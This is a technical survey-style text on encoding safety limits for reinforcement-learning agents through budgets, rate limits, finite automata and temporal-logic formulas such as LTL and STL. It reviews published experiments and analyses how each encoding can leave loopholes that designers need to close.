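In budgeted reinforcement learning, the policy sets its own remaining budget. Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019), in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, train a policy that takes its current budget $\beta$ as input and outputs both an action and the budget for the next step. That budget becomes the policy's next input, without the environment subtracting anything from it.

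The policy can't increase its allowance freely, because a larger allowance for the next step raises the expected future cost, which counts against the present allowance $\beta$. If $Q_c$ is the expected cost of a choice, including everything that follows from it, then the average of $Q_c$ over the policy's choices must not exceed $\beta$. Ignoring discounting, a policy with an allowance of 5 that takes an action costing 2 can pass on 3 to the next step, or pass on either 0 or 6 with equal probability.

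Carrara and colleagues show that the best policy needs to mix at most two choices at a time. If one has an expected cost of $q_1 \le \beta$ and the other a cost of $q_2 > \beta$, the policy takes the dearer one with probability

$$p = \frac{\beta - q_1}{q_2 - q_1}.$$

With an allowance of 3 and choices that cost 2 and 6, the agent takes the one that costs 6 a quarter of the time, so its average cost is exactly 3.

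When two policies earn the same reward, their definition of an optimal policy favors the one with the lower safety cost. Sauté lacks this useful tie-break. Its altered reward does not depend on safety costs while the budget lasts, so an optimal agent has no reason to avoid pointless harm that fits within the budget.

A Bellman equation still holds, but with weaker guarantees than in an ordinary decision process. Applying it repeatedly does not necessarily bring two different starting guesses closer together, so the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge, and the equation is not guaranteed to have only one solution. Carrara and colleagues did see the algorithm converge in their experiments.

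### One policy for many budgets

A policy that takes the budget as an input doesn't have to be retrained when the limit changes. Sootla and colleagues tested this by training separate policies for budgets of 40, 60 and 80. They ran the policies trained at 60 with budgets of 40 and 80, changing only the starting value of the remaining budget. These policies performed about as well as the ones trained for those budgets, although a few runs were outliers. Policies trained on budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 kept within the limit more reliably at 40 and 80 than the policies trained only at 60.

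A likely reason is that training on one budget ties the remaining budget to the stage of the episode. An agent trained at 60 never sees a value above 60, and it sees 40 only after it has used 20. An agent trained on random budgets sees 40 at the start of some episodes and late in others, so it can learn what the number means regardless of the stage. This works only if the designer measures all the budgets on one scale. If each budget starts at 1, a reading of 0.5 means 20 units in one episode and 40 in another. Both test budgets were well inside the training range, so the result is evidence of interpolation, and a designer can't use it to predict behavior at a budget of 5 or 150.

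Carrara and colleagues compared their single model with a set of ten policies, each trained with a different fixed penalty on cost. In one task, a dialogue system had to fill in a form. It could ask for answers by voice and risk mishearing them, or ask the user to type on a keypad and risk the user hanging up. In the other, a simulated car on a two-lane road could overtake slow traffic by using the oncoming lane, and the budget limited the share of time it spent there. The single model did almost as well as the set in both tasks.

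The policy kept to every budget in the dialogue task. In the driving task, however, it had an average cost of about 0.1 under the strictest budget, zero, which means it spent roughly a tenth of the time in the oncoming lane. Carrara and colleagues suggest that the network and the limited sample of experience made it underestimate the cost of its actions. A policy that accepts any budget as input may therefore fail to respect some of them. The plots show only averages over many runs, not how far individual runs went over budget.

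Varying the budget can also help during training. In their paper on safe exploration, Sootla and colleagues noticed that agents with smaller budgets caused smaller bursts of harm early in training, so they started with a strict budget and raised it step by step to the intended one. On the pendulum task, this reduced the number of training runs that broke a per-run limit. There was still an initial burst of violations, since the agent has to discover what is unsafe, and training needed more data because the agent in effect learned a series of policies.

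### Work without an end

A fixed total makes little sense for an agent that never stops, because any regular amount of harm will exhaust it eventually. The natural limit is then a rate, such as an average of 0.1 units per step. Yu and colleagues adapt the remaining budget to this case by keeping a running tally of the excess. If $b$ is the permitted average, the tally $y$ starts at zero and changes by

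$$y_{t+1} = y_t + c(s_t,a_t) - b.$$

(Their algorithm also rounds it to a grid.) A positive tally means the agent has so far caused more harm than the rate allows, and a negative one means it has caused less.

An infinite penalty for going above zero would be too harsh here, since the agent can make up for an excess later. Yu and colleagues instead use a penalty function that is zero for a negative tally, rises slowly at first and then becomes a straight line:

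$$\Phi(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & y \le 0,\\ \Lambda y^2/(2W) & 0 < y \le W,\\ \Lambda\,(y - W/2) & y > W \end{cases}$$

The constant $\Lambda$ sets the final slope of $\Phi$, and $W$ sets the point where its linear part begins. At each step, the agent receives $r(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(y_t) - \Phi(y_{t+1})$, so it loses reward when the tally rises above zero and regains it when the tally falls again. Over a run, the intermediate $\Phi$ terms cancel, leaving the ordinary reward minus $\Phi$ of the final tally. The proof requires that no single step bring a huge penalty, and this holds because the slope never exceeds $\Lambda$.

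Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the reward lost relative to the best policy and the total excess over the limit both grow at most roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. With a hundred times as many steps, the bound on the total excess is about ten times as large, so the bound on the excess per step is about a tenth as large. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, known rewards and costs, and a policy that stays below the limit by a known margin. The algorithm also requires advance knowledge of how much certain long-run values vary between states. In ten simulated runs of 32,000 steps on a small problem, the lost reward and the total excess both grew more slowly than the number of steps, while the total excess of two competing algorithms grew in proportion to it.

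A limit on average harm per step is much weaker than a per-run budget, because harmless steps can build up unlimited credit to offset harmful ones. With a permitted average of 0.1, a thousand harmless steps earn a credit of 100. The agent could then cause one unit of harm at each of the next 111 steps without penalty. If harm is worse when it comes in bursts, a designer would have to cap the credit or add a second limit over a shorter period.

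### What a visible budget changes

Sootla and colleagues removed the budget number and the penalty one at a time on the double pendulum to separate their effects. Without the penalty, the agent could still see its remaining budget but behaved much like one trained without any limit, because seeing the budget gave it no reason to stay within it.

When Sootla and colleagues kept the penalty but hid the remaining budget from the agent, it stayed well below the limit and did much worse at the task. They think it "hedges its bets" by leaving part of the allowance unused, since it can't tell how close it is to the penalty. The agent that could see its budget used nearly all of it. In this experiment, a visible budget led to more reward but also more harm, though the harm stayed within the limit the designer had set.

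In the pendulum swing-up task, hiding the budget from the policy made little difference. Sootla and colleagues explain that every test run began from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget was similar at the same point in each run, and a policy could do well without seeing it. They warn that experimenters can therefore easily overlook the benefit of showing the budget. (The paper's text and its plot caption disagree about which panel shows which task, but this explanation fits only the text's labeling.) Testing whether visibility matters therefore requires runs that reach the same situation with different remaining budgets.

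These experiments measured how much of the budget the agents used, but not when they used it. The double pendulum's budget is enough to hold the first rod upright for 80 of the 200 steps. The total is the same whether those 80 steps come at the start, at the end or scattered throughout.

The policies in these experiments also could not have shown late spending in the strict sense, because Sauté adds the remaining budget to the observation but not the time step. Given the same situation and the same remaining budget, such a policy chooses each action with the same probability at step 20 as at step 180.

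## Encoding the limit as an automaton

A remaining budget can't express a limit on the order of events. Suppose a warehouse robot that has handled wet goods may not enter the cold store until it has passed through the drying bay. Whether these three events violate the limit depends on their order, so the agent has to remember how much of the forbidden pattern it has completed, which a finite automaton can track.

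### Events, machine states and the product

A finite automaton has a finite set of states $Q$, including a start state $q_0$, and a finite alphabet $\Sigma$ of events. A transition function $\delta(q,e)$ gives the next state when event $e$ occurs in state $q$, and a set $F$ contains the states that signal a violation. The automaton reads one event at a time, and its current state is its only record of past events.

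Sensors and simulators produce positions and speeds, not events, so the designer also writes a *labelling function* $L$, which turns each raw step (state, action and next state) into an event from the alphabet. For the cold store, $L$ must determine from the robot's coordinates whether the robot has crossed the doorway.

In the automaton encoding, the agent observes the pair $(s,q)$ of environment state and machine state. The pairs form a new decision process, the *product* of environment and machine:

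$$P\big((s',q')\mid (s,q),a\big)=\begin{cases}P(s'\mid s,a) & \text{if } q'=\delta\big(q,L(s,a,s')\big),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The Bellman equation applies to the pairs of position and machine state, as it does with the remaining budget. With 100 positions and 8 machine states, there are up to 800 pairs. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains that the name "product" comes from the Cartesian product of the two sets of states, and traces the training of policies in such products to 2014 work by Sadigh and colleagues.

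### A machine against dithering

*Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses a small automaton to stop an agent from *dithering*, or moving left, right, left, right in a row or right, left, right, left. One correct automaton for this rule has eight states: a start, a violation, and three stages for each of the two patterns. In the run below, each stage is named for the recent moves that could still become a forbidden pattern, and "pause" stands for any event other than a move.

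| Event | Machine state afterwards | Further events needed for a violation |
|---|---|---|
| (episode begins) | start | 4 |
| left | L | 3 |
| right | LR | 2 |
| left | LRL | 1 |
| pause | start | 4 |
| left | L | 3 |
| left | L | 3 |
| right | LR | 2 |
| left | LRL | 1 |
| right | violation | 0 |

The repeated left in the middle is easy to get wrong. It can't continue the pattern, but it can begin a new one, so the machine has to stay at L. Quint and colleagues note beside their drawing of the machine that every transition not drawn returns to the start. If a designer applied that convention to the repeated left, the last three events would take the machine only to RLR, and it would miss the violation. Comparing the machine with a direct search for the pattern would expose mistakes like this one, and with three kinds of event there are only 243 sequences of length five to check.

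### Costs, refunds and look-ahead

Quint and colleagues turn a machine into a safety cost by adding a function $G$ that assigns a cost to each machine state, usually zero except at a violation. At each step, the labelling function produces an event, the machine moves to its next state, and $G$ gives that state's cost. The designer can then limit the total cost with standard methods or subtract a multiple of it from the reward. If the labelling function has its own memory, the agent needs to observe that memory as well as the machine state.

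A cost that appears only at the violation gives the agent no warning. Quint and colleagues add that the large penalty needed to keep violations rare can make the agent too cautious early in training. They therefore offer a learned cost that rises as a violation comes closer:

$$G'(q_{t-1},q_t)=G(q_t)+\beta\big(\gamma\,\Phi(q_t)-\Phi(q_{t-1})\big),\qquad \Phi(q)=\left(\tfrac12\right)^{\bar t(q)/t_{\text{base}}}$$

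Here $\bar t(q)$ is the average number of steps the current policy takes from machine state $q$ to a violation, estimated from its runs. The baseline $t_{\text{base}}$ is the episode length divided by the cost limit, and $\beta$ scales the extra cost. With 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, the baseline is 40 steps. A machine state that averages 80 steps to a violation has $\Phi = 0.25$, and one that averages 10 steps has $\Phi \approx 0.84$. With $\beta = 1$ and no discounting, moving from the first to the second adds 0.59 to the cost, and moving back subtracts 0.59.

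Because of the refunds, the learned cost can guide training without changing which policy is best. But a refund can make the cost of a step negative, so the designer should check the budget against the original costs. If the designer instead applied an undiscounted budget to $G'$ with $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that stayed in the state with $\Phi = 0.84$ would get back about 0.008 at every step, or 8.4 over 1,000 steps, which would reward it for staying near a violation. This effect cancels in a total discounted at the same rate.

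For limits that allow no violations, Quint and colleagues use look-ahead. Before the agent acts, the program works out which event the chosen action would produce and checks whether that event would put the machine in a violation state. If it would, the program checks the agent's next-best action, continuing until it finds a permitted one. In three Atari games, agents tested with look-ahead had no violations.

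Agents trained with look-ahead and then tested without it had mixed results. One rule forbade moving in the same direction four times in a row. In Breakout, these agents broke it about 0.09 times per 100 steps, compared with 13.6 for agents trained without any limit. In Space Invaders, they broke it 14.6 times per 100 steps, compared with 10.9 for the unrestricted agents. Training an agent with violations blocked may therefore teach it to keep the limit or to rely on the block.

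Looking one event ahead works only if a permitted action is always available, as it was in these games. In *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints*, Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar (2022) show how events outside the agent's control can break this condition. In their example, a robot must deliver each item to a one-item buffer within five steps of picking it up. It picks up an item while the buffer is full, expecting a second robot to empty it. If the second robot then breaks down, the first may be unable to meet the five-step limit.

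In control theory, a limit is enforceable exactly when no uncontrollable event can turn a permitted history into a forbidden one. Raman and colleagues apply this result before training begins. If a limit fails the test, the theory gives the most permissive enforceable rule within it. In the example, that rule lets the robot pick up an item only when the buffer is empty. Like the minimal budget of the previous section, it requires the agent to leave room for the worst the environment can do.

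### Results in Safety Gym

Quint and colleagues tested their method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach goals, press buttons or push a box without touching hazards. They used a Lagrangian method with a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode, and trained agents both with and without the machine state in the observation. The table covers six of the twelve environments and gives each figure as a fraction of the result for an agent trained without a limit.

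| Environment | Reward, with machine state | Reward, without | Violations, with machine state | Violations, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Push2 | 0.938 | 0.670 | 0.173 | 0.295 |
| Car-Push2 | 0.256 | 0.025 | 0.086 | 0.115 |
| Point-Push1 | 0.549 | 0.692 | 0.042 | 0.496 |
| Point-Goal1 | 0.750 | 0.918 | 0.427 | 0.925 |
| Point-Goal2 | 0.195 | 0.021 | 0.083 | 0.062 |
| Car-Button2 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.147 | 0.009 |

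At the end of training, the agents that observed the machine state had fewer violations in nine of the twelve environments and more in three (Point-Goal2, Car-Button1 and Car-Button2). They earned less reward in five. They did better on both measures in four environments, although the paper counts six. The paper's count fits if one replaces final violations with the cost accumulated over the whole of training. Observing the machine state most clearly reduced harm during learning, since this accumulated cost was lower in eleven environments.

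These figures have no error bars, and because they are relative, they don't show which agents stayed within 25. In some environments, such as Car-Button2, both agents earned almost nothing, so few violations there may only mean that the robot did little.

The benefit probably did not come from memory either. The machine in these tasks sorts the distance to the nearest hazard into ten bands and signals a violation on contact. The robot's sensors already showed that distance, so the machine state mostly presented it in a more convenient form. The machine also did not count how much of the budget of 25 the robot had used. Unless the designer adds states that count, an agent can therefore see how close it is to the next violation but not how much of its budget remains.

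### What the agent can exploit

An agent at LRL in the dithering machine can identify the only event that would now be a violation. As long as it controls its next move, it has no incentive to stay further from a violation. It can repeat left, right, left and pause forever, because each pause returns the machine to the start. Under a budget, by contrast, a pause doesn't erase harm that has already been counted. Whether the agent is exploiting the rule depends on the rule's purpose. If the pause lets a hot motor cool, the agent is behaving as intended. If the designer wanted to stop the robot from wasting time on the spot, the rule has failed, because the robot still does so.

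The limit can also stop restraining the agent near the end of an episode, for example when two steps remain and a violation would take three more events. Quint and colleagues reset the automaton at the start of each episode, so it misses any pattern that begins in one episode and ends in the next. If the robot keeps working between episodes, the automaton should keep running too.

An agent can also exploit the labelling function, because an event it misses never reaches the machine. In one of Quint and colleagues' tasks, the machine limits a robot arm's total force over three steps to 4.0, and the labelling function first converts forces into increments of 0.2. If it rounds down, three steps at 1.39 count as 3.6, although they add up to 4.17.

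Imperfect sensors have a similar effect. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) points out that robot sensors, which serve as a labelling function, are seldom perfect. A reward machine is an automaton that determines rewards. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) lists several ways to act on uncertain labels. The simplest treats an event as having occurred whenever its probability exceeds 0.5, while another keeps a probability for each possible machine state.

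The choice matters for an agent under a limit. Suppose a sensor gives a 45% probability, on each of four occasions, that the robot has entered a forbidden area. The simple rule records no entries, yet if the four readings are independent, the chance of at least one real entry is 91%. Training for reward would favour any movement that keeps the sensor's probability just below half. This is an inference from the incentive, not a measured result, but it is a good reason for a designer to test the labelling function on the trained agent's own behaviour as well as on ordinary runs.

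Finally, as under a chance constraint, the agent may have no reason to avoid further harm after a violation. In the machines that Raman and colleagues build from lists of safe sequences, the violation state is *absorbing*, meaning the machine never leaves it. If the designer penalizes only entry into that state, later harm brings no further penalty. Penalizing every step in the state helps only in part. In a delivery task, Raman and colleagues give the agent −20 at every step after it picks up items in the wrong order, compared with −10 at the start of an ordinary run. This gives the agent a strong reason not to enter the state, but the penalty is the same whatever it does next, so it can't discourage a second mistake. To discourage later harm, the designer has to make the machine return to normal after a violation and count again, or penalize each new harmful event separately.

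### Limits that change with the stage of the task

A rule can also apply to only part of a task, as in "Stay out of the painted area until you have collected the key." *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) handles such rules by giving each machine state its own safety condition. The method builds the machine from a logical formula and finds the dead ends, the states from which the task can no longer succeed. Each state's safety condition requires the agent to avoid whatever would trigger a transition from that state into a dead end. In the example, the condition "outside the painted area" applies only until the agent has the key.

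Their limit isn't a total. At each step, a number $c$ measures the margin by which the agent satisfies the current condition, and it is negative if the agent violates it. The limit applies to the smallest margin over the rest of the run:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{t} c(s_t,q_t,a_t)\Big] > 0$$

The agent learns one function that predicts this minimum and another that predicts reward. It then takes the action with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted minimum is above zero. If no action qualifies, it takes the safest action.

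Manganaris and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot. In the three tasks with safety conditions, its success rates ranged from 60% to 100%, while neither of two earlier methods exceeded 15%. One of those methods ended the run at a violation, and the other subtracted a large penalty. The lowest result, 60% for the point mass when a forbidden area disappeared partway through, has a standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points over five training runs. Three runs that always succeeded and two that always failed would produce that figure, so training was unreliable in a way the average doesn't show.

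When they replaced the minimum with a discounted sum of costs, success in the safety tasks fell from 75.4% to 4.6%, even with the best of the four limits they tried on the sum. Their explanation is that predicting whether any violation lies ahead is easier than predicting the total cost of all future violations. This is a good reason to use the minimum for a prohibition, but a budget depends on the total, and the minimum can't distinguish one violation from ten equally bad ones.

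The formula also has the weakness of any average limit, since comfortable margins in most runs can offset violations in a few. But the agent still has to avoid the same harm after a first violation, because Manganaris and colleagues give the dead ends safety conditions too, and the prediction covers only the future.

### Limits nobody has written down

Sometimes people can recognise an unsafe run without being able to state the rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, Low and Kumar (2024) learn the limit from runs labelled only "safe" or "unsafe". They train a recurrent neural network in place of a machine, and the network updates a summary $h$ of the past at every step. The network estimates the probability that each step is safe from the current state, action and summary, and the product of these probabilities gives the probability that the whole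 run is safe. The agent observes $h$ much as it would observe a machine state.

In most of their tests, the hidden rule applied to a moving window. In the circle-running tasks, for example, the agent could spend at most 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. The network learned from about 400,000 runs per task by an agent without a limit, and it classified 97–99% of runs correctly. Low and Kumar then trained agents, with and without $h$ in their observations, to keep the rule in 90% of runs, and checked them against the true rule. The agents that observed $h$ did better in three tasks: two with simulated walking robots, Walker and Hopper, and one with a car driving in a circle.

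The agents without $h$ still did decently in almost all tasks. Low and Kumar suggest that one can often infer the history from the current state. A robot that is running fast now has probably been running fast for the last 50 steps, so its present speed is informative about its average.

In a later paper, Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, apply the idea to a hidden budget. The method knows neither the safety cost nor the limit. It learns only from labels that say whether a run has already exceeded the limit at certain checkpoints, and it assumes that a violation can't be undone. If $\hat p_t$ is the estimated probability that the run is still within the limit after step $t$, the learned cost of that step is

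$$\tilde c_t = -\log\frac{\hat p_t}{\hat p_{t-1}}.$$

A step that lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3 counts for about 1.1, while a further fall from 0.30 to 0.29 counts for only 0.03. Low and colleagues also retrain the network as the agent's behaviour changes, which makes it harder for the agent to exploit an old mistake in the network.

The true limit in the tests was 25 units. The agents' average costs stayed within it in all eight tasks of the main comparison, ranging from 11.3 to 24.1. A simpler method that estimated the cost and the limit separately exceeded the limit in five of the eight.

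However, the learned cost typically peaks near the step at which the hidden total first crosses 25. Units of harm well before that step add little learned cost, and so do those after it, because the network has already classified the run as a violation. Low and colleagues' agents used much of the hidden allowance in some tasks. In HalfCheetah, a running task, their average cost was 22.4, compared with 2.1 for a Lagrangian agent that knew the true cost and limit. But they also earned less reward, about 2,370 against 3,010, so the extra harm looks more like a result of imperfect learning than clever use of a budget.

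## Encoding the limit as a temporal-logic formula

A designer who draws an automaton by hand can easily get a transition wrong, as the repeated left in the dithering machine showed. The designer can instead write the rule as a temporal-logic formula and have a program build the automaton. A formula can also serve as a score, because some temporal logics measure how strongly a run satisfies or violates a rule. These two uses give a trained agent different incentives to follow the rule.

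### Four operators

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences of steps. At each step, a statement such as "the robot is in the cold store" is either true or false. LTL adds operators for time to the ordinary "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$), "not" ($\neg$) and "implies" ($\to$). $X\,a$ ("next") is true if $a$ holds at the next step. $a\,U\,b$ ("until") is true if $b$ holds now or at some later step and $a$ holds at every step until then. $F\,a$ ("eventually") means $a$ holds now or at some later step, and $G\,a$ ("always") means $a$ holds now and at every later step.

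A first attempt at the cold-store rule might be

$$G\big(\text{wet} \to (\neg\text{cold}\;U\;\text{dry})\big).$$

This is too strict, because "until" requires the drying to happen. A robot that handles wet goods and then parks for the night without drying off breaks the rule even if it never goes near the cold store. The operator "release" removes that requirement. The formula $\text{dry}\;R\;\neg\text{cold}$ keeps the robot out up to and including the step at which it dries off, or forever if it never does. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, use this difference to recognise safety rules automatically. They classify a formula as a safety rule if it contains no "until" (or "eventually", which is a kind of "until") and negates only basic statements.

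### From a rule to a monitor

Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic (2021), in *Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers*, give a robot on a grid the rule that it must never spend two steps in a row in a cell marked $d$:

$$\varphi = G\,\neg(d \wedge X\,d)$$

One way to monitor this limit is to update, after each step, the formula that the rest of the run must satisfy. At the start, this formula is $\varphi$. If the robot is not at $d$, the step can't begin a violation, so the formula remains $\varphi$. If the robot is at $d$, the rest of the run must satisfy $\varphi$ and also begin somewhere other than $d$, so the formula becomes $\varphi \wedge \neg d$. On the next step, being elsewhere returns the formula to $\varphi$, while being at $d$ again makes it permanently false.

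| What the run must still satisfy | After a step elsewhere | After a step at $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ | $\varphi \wedge \neg d$ |
| $\varphi \wedge \neg d$ | $\varphi$ | false |
| false | false | false |

No other formulas arise, so the monitor has three states, the same number as the automaton in the paper. The agent observes the monitor's current state along with its own position, as in the previous section's product.

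### Time bounds and margins

LTL has no explicit time bounds and doesn't measure how close a run came to violating a formula. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds both. Each basic statement in STL is a measured quantity, such as the distance to the nearest person minus two metres, and is true when that quantity is at least zero. STL's operators carry time intervals. For example, $F_{[0,90]}\,\text{charger}$ means that the robot reaches a charger within 90 steps, and $G_{[0,210]}F_{[0,90]}\,\text{charger}$ means that at every step from 0 to 210, the robot reaches a charger within the next 90 steps.

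An STL formula also has a *robustness score*, $\rho$. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) gives the standard rules. The score of a basic statement is its margin, "not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the lower of two scores and "or" the higher. The temporal operators do the same across time:

$$\rho(G_{[a,b]}\varphi, t) = \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t'), \qquad \rho(F_{[a,b]}\varphi, t) = \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t')$$

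For "until", each moment at which the second condition could end the wait is given the lower of two scores, the second condition's score at that moment and the first condition's worst score up to then. The highest of these values is the run's score. A positive score means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative score means that it doesn't. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) says that the size of the score reflects how strongly the run satisfies or violates the formula.

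### Rewarding acceptance

A designer can train an agent on a formula by compiling it to an automaton and rewarding the agent while the automaton accepts. For a safety rule, Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic give a small reward $r$ at each step without a violation and discount future rewards by a factor of $1-r$ per step. A run that never breaks the rule then earns a total of 1, and a run that breaks it after $k$ safe steps earns $1-(1-r)^k$. As $r$ approaches zero, so does the second total, and the expected total therefore approaches the probability of never breaking the rule.

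With any fixed $r$, however, a late violation reduces the total reward less than an early one. At the paper's value of 0.0001, a run that breaks the rule after 1,000 steps earns about 0.10, while one that breaks it after 10,000 earns 0.63. The paper proves that when there are finitely many states, the safest actions are optimal if $r$ is small enough, but how small it must be depends on the environment, which the designer may not know. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) notes that no translation from LTL to discounted rewards preserves the optimal policies in general, and proposes long-run average rewards instead.

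The designer must also decide whether to put the safety rule and the task into one formula. On the robot's grid, one route to the goal area leads through $d$. It always reaches the goal, but with probability 0.2 the robot slips and spends two steps in a row at $d$, which breaks the safety rule. The other route never breaks the rule, but the robot gets stuck with probability 0.36. An agent that maximises the probability of satisfying both requirements together picks the first route, because that probability is 0.8 there and 0.64 on the second. Bozkurt and colleagues rank safety first, then the task, then ordinary reward, and their agent learned to take the second route.

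That ranking puts the smallest gain in safety above any amount of task success, whereas the combined formula is lax about safety. A designer with a tolerable risk in mind can state it directly as a chance constraint. A constraint that allows a 20% risk of violation would permit the first route, and one that allows 10% would not permit the robot to take it every time.

### Rewarding the margin

The other option is to use the robustness score as the reward. This gives the agent feedback on near misses, but for a rule of the form "always keep a positive margin", the score depends only on the worst moment of the run. If the margins in four steps are +0.5, −0.3, +0.4 and −0.2, the score is −0.3.

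| Step | Margin | Robustness score so far | Total depth of breaches so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | +0.4 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 |

The second breach doesn't change the score. After step 2, the agent can go as deep as −0.3 as often as it likes without lowering its score, so it should take any such breach that saves time. A safety budget deducts for both breaches, either 0.5 for their combined depth or two units for their number.

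Before the first breach, though, the score can reward more caution than a budget does. An agent that passes people with a margin of one centimetre uses none of its budget, but it can raise its score by keeping further away. This incentive weakens once the agent has had to squeeze through a narrow doorway, because keeping a wider margin than it had there no longer raises the score.

Taking the minimum can also hide a breach when the task is unfinished. If the formula is "always keep a positive margin and eventually reach the goal", and the agent's closest approach leaves it 5 units short, the whole formula scores −5 whether or not the agent also had a breach of 0.3. Comparing 5 with 0.3 may not make sense either, since one could be in metres and the other in metres per second. Adalat and Belardinelli avoid this mismatch of units by scaling every quantity to between 0 and 1.

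To learn from the score, the agent has to see enough history to predict it. For a plain "always", one number is enough, the lowest margin so far. Adalat and Belardinelli keep such numbers in registers that a monitor updates at every step. But the product they define includes the monitor's state without its registers, so an agent can't tell whether its lowest margin so far is 0.9 or 0.1. A shortcut with a margin of 0.3 would lower its score in the first case but not in the second. A designer should therefore show the agent the registers too. Nested time bounds require more information, and for the charger formula, a simple approach is to show the agent its last 90 steps.

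### Smoothed and cumulative scores

The hard minimum is also awkward for methods that improve a plan by following gradients, because a small change to any margin except the lowest has no effect. *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) replaces the minimum and maximum in each operator with smooth versions. A common smooth minimum of margins $m_1,\dots,m_n$ is

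$$-\frac{1}{k}\log \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-k m_i},$$

which approaches the true minimum as $k$ grows. With $k = 10$, the four margins above score −0.331. If the last had been +0.2 instead of −0.2, the score would be −0.301. The second breach now costs something, but only 0.03. A smaller $k$ would make it cost more, at the price of a less faithful score. The smooth minimum can fall below the true one by as much as $\log(n)/k$, so a run of 100 steps with a steady margin of +0.4 scores −0.06 at $k = 10$, as if it had broken the rule.

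Cumulative scores change the incentive more. *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (2019) defines two scores, one for the portions of a run that satisfy the formula and one for the portions that violate it. In the example, the violating margins add up to −0.5, so both breaches count. A safety budget that adds up the depth of the breach at each step would give the same total with the opposite sign. The designer still has to choose how large a total to allow.

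The designer also has to keep the two scores separate. The satisfying margins in the example add up to +0.9, and combining the two totals would give the run a reward of +0.4, so time spent well within the limit would offset breaches. For an "eventually" formula, adding up the satisfying portions rewards the agent for staying at a place it only needed to visit once.

### Risk, delay and runs without an end

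*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2023) argues more broadly against training on rewards alone. Reward machines, it argues, take a finite-horizon view of the environment, even if a discounted one, and can therefore produce behaviour that the designer did not intend. In the paper's example, a robot patrols the four corner rooms of an office and earns a reward for each completed round. A dangling wire blocks the corridor between rooms A and B. The robot can avoid the wire by going from A to B through the other two rooms and then retracing its steps. Or it can try to fix the wire, which would let it use a shorter loop from then on but has a 1/5 probability of disabling the robot permanently. The robot tries to fix the wire because the benefit of shorter rounds outweighs the risk.

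Whether this happens depends on the lengths of the routes. Let the short round take $m$ steps and the safe one $n$, and ignore the time spent on the repair. In the long run, the robot averages $0.8/m$ completed rounds per step if it takes the risk and $1/n$ if it doesn't. Taking the risk therefore gives a higher rate whenever the safe round is more than 25% longer than the short one. With four corridors of equal length, the safe round covers six corridor lengths and the short one four, so the safe round is 50% longer. The robot would then take the risk even without discounting or a finite horizon.

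Discounting makes matters worse. If $m = 100$ and $n = 120$, the safe patrol completes more rounds in the long run, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the risky plan is worth 0.46 and the safe one 0.43. Still, the main cause, as Hahn and colleagues note, is that maximising expected reward is different from maximising the probability of getting any reward. A designer could also fix this example with a safety cost for damage and a per-run budget of zero, which would forbid the repair.

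Their remedy combines rewards with an *ω-regular* condition, a requirement on infinite runs that a finite automaton can check. A run satisfies the condition if the automaton makes accepting moves infinitely often, here one for each completed round. The agent first maximises the probability of patrolling forever, and only then its discounted reward. After 350,000 training episodes on the office task, it learned to patrol without going near the wire.

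However, such a condition is a poor safety limit because it has no deadline. Hahn and colleagues prove that an optimal policy may not exist, with the example of an agent that earns 1 for action $a$ and nothing for action $b$ but has to choose $b$ infinitely often. It can always increase its total by delaying $b$ further. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that waits 1,000 steps before its first $b$ has by then collected 99.996 of a possible 100 and can still satisfy the condition. If $b$ were a safety inspection, the robot could work uninspected for any finite time.

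### Training with formulas in 2025 and 2026

STL's time bounds supply the missing deadlines, but the agent then has to track them. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) compiles the formula into an automaton with a clock. Suppose that whenever a robot leaves a target area, it must return within one time unit. When the robot leaves, the automaton splits into two copies. One continues to monitor for further departures, while the other starts a timer and permanently accepts if the robot returns in time or permanently rejects if it doesn't. The agent observes a list of these copies and their clock readings, so it sees its open deadlines instead of its whole past.

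The tasks used five simulated environments, from a cart with a pole to a robot hand. The agent had to move a measured position above 3 and later below −3, always staying between −6 and 6. In the harder version, it also had to return to the central region within 30 steps of visiting either target. The competing agents received the robustness score as reward and either saw their last 5, 50 or 500 positions or used a recurrent network to remember them. They did much worse once the deadline was added, while the agents with the reward machine satisfied the harder formula in all or nearly all runs. The comparison changed the memory and the reward together, so it can't show which mattered more. It also doesn't test the incentive for a second safety breach, because every episode ended at the first.

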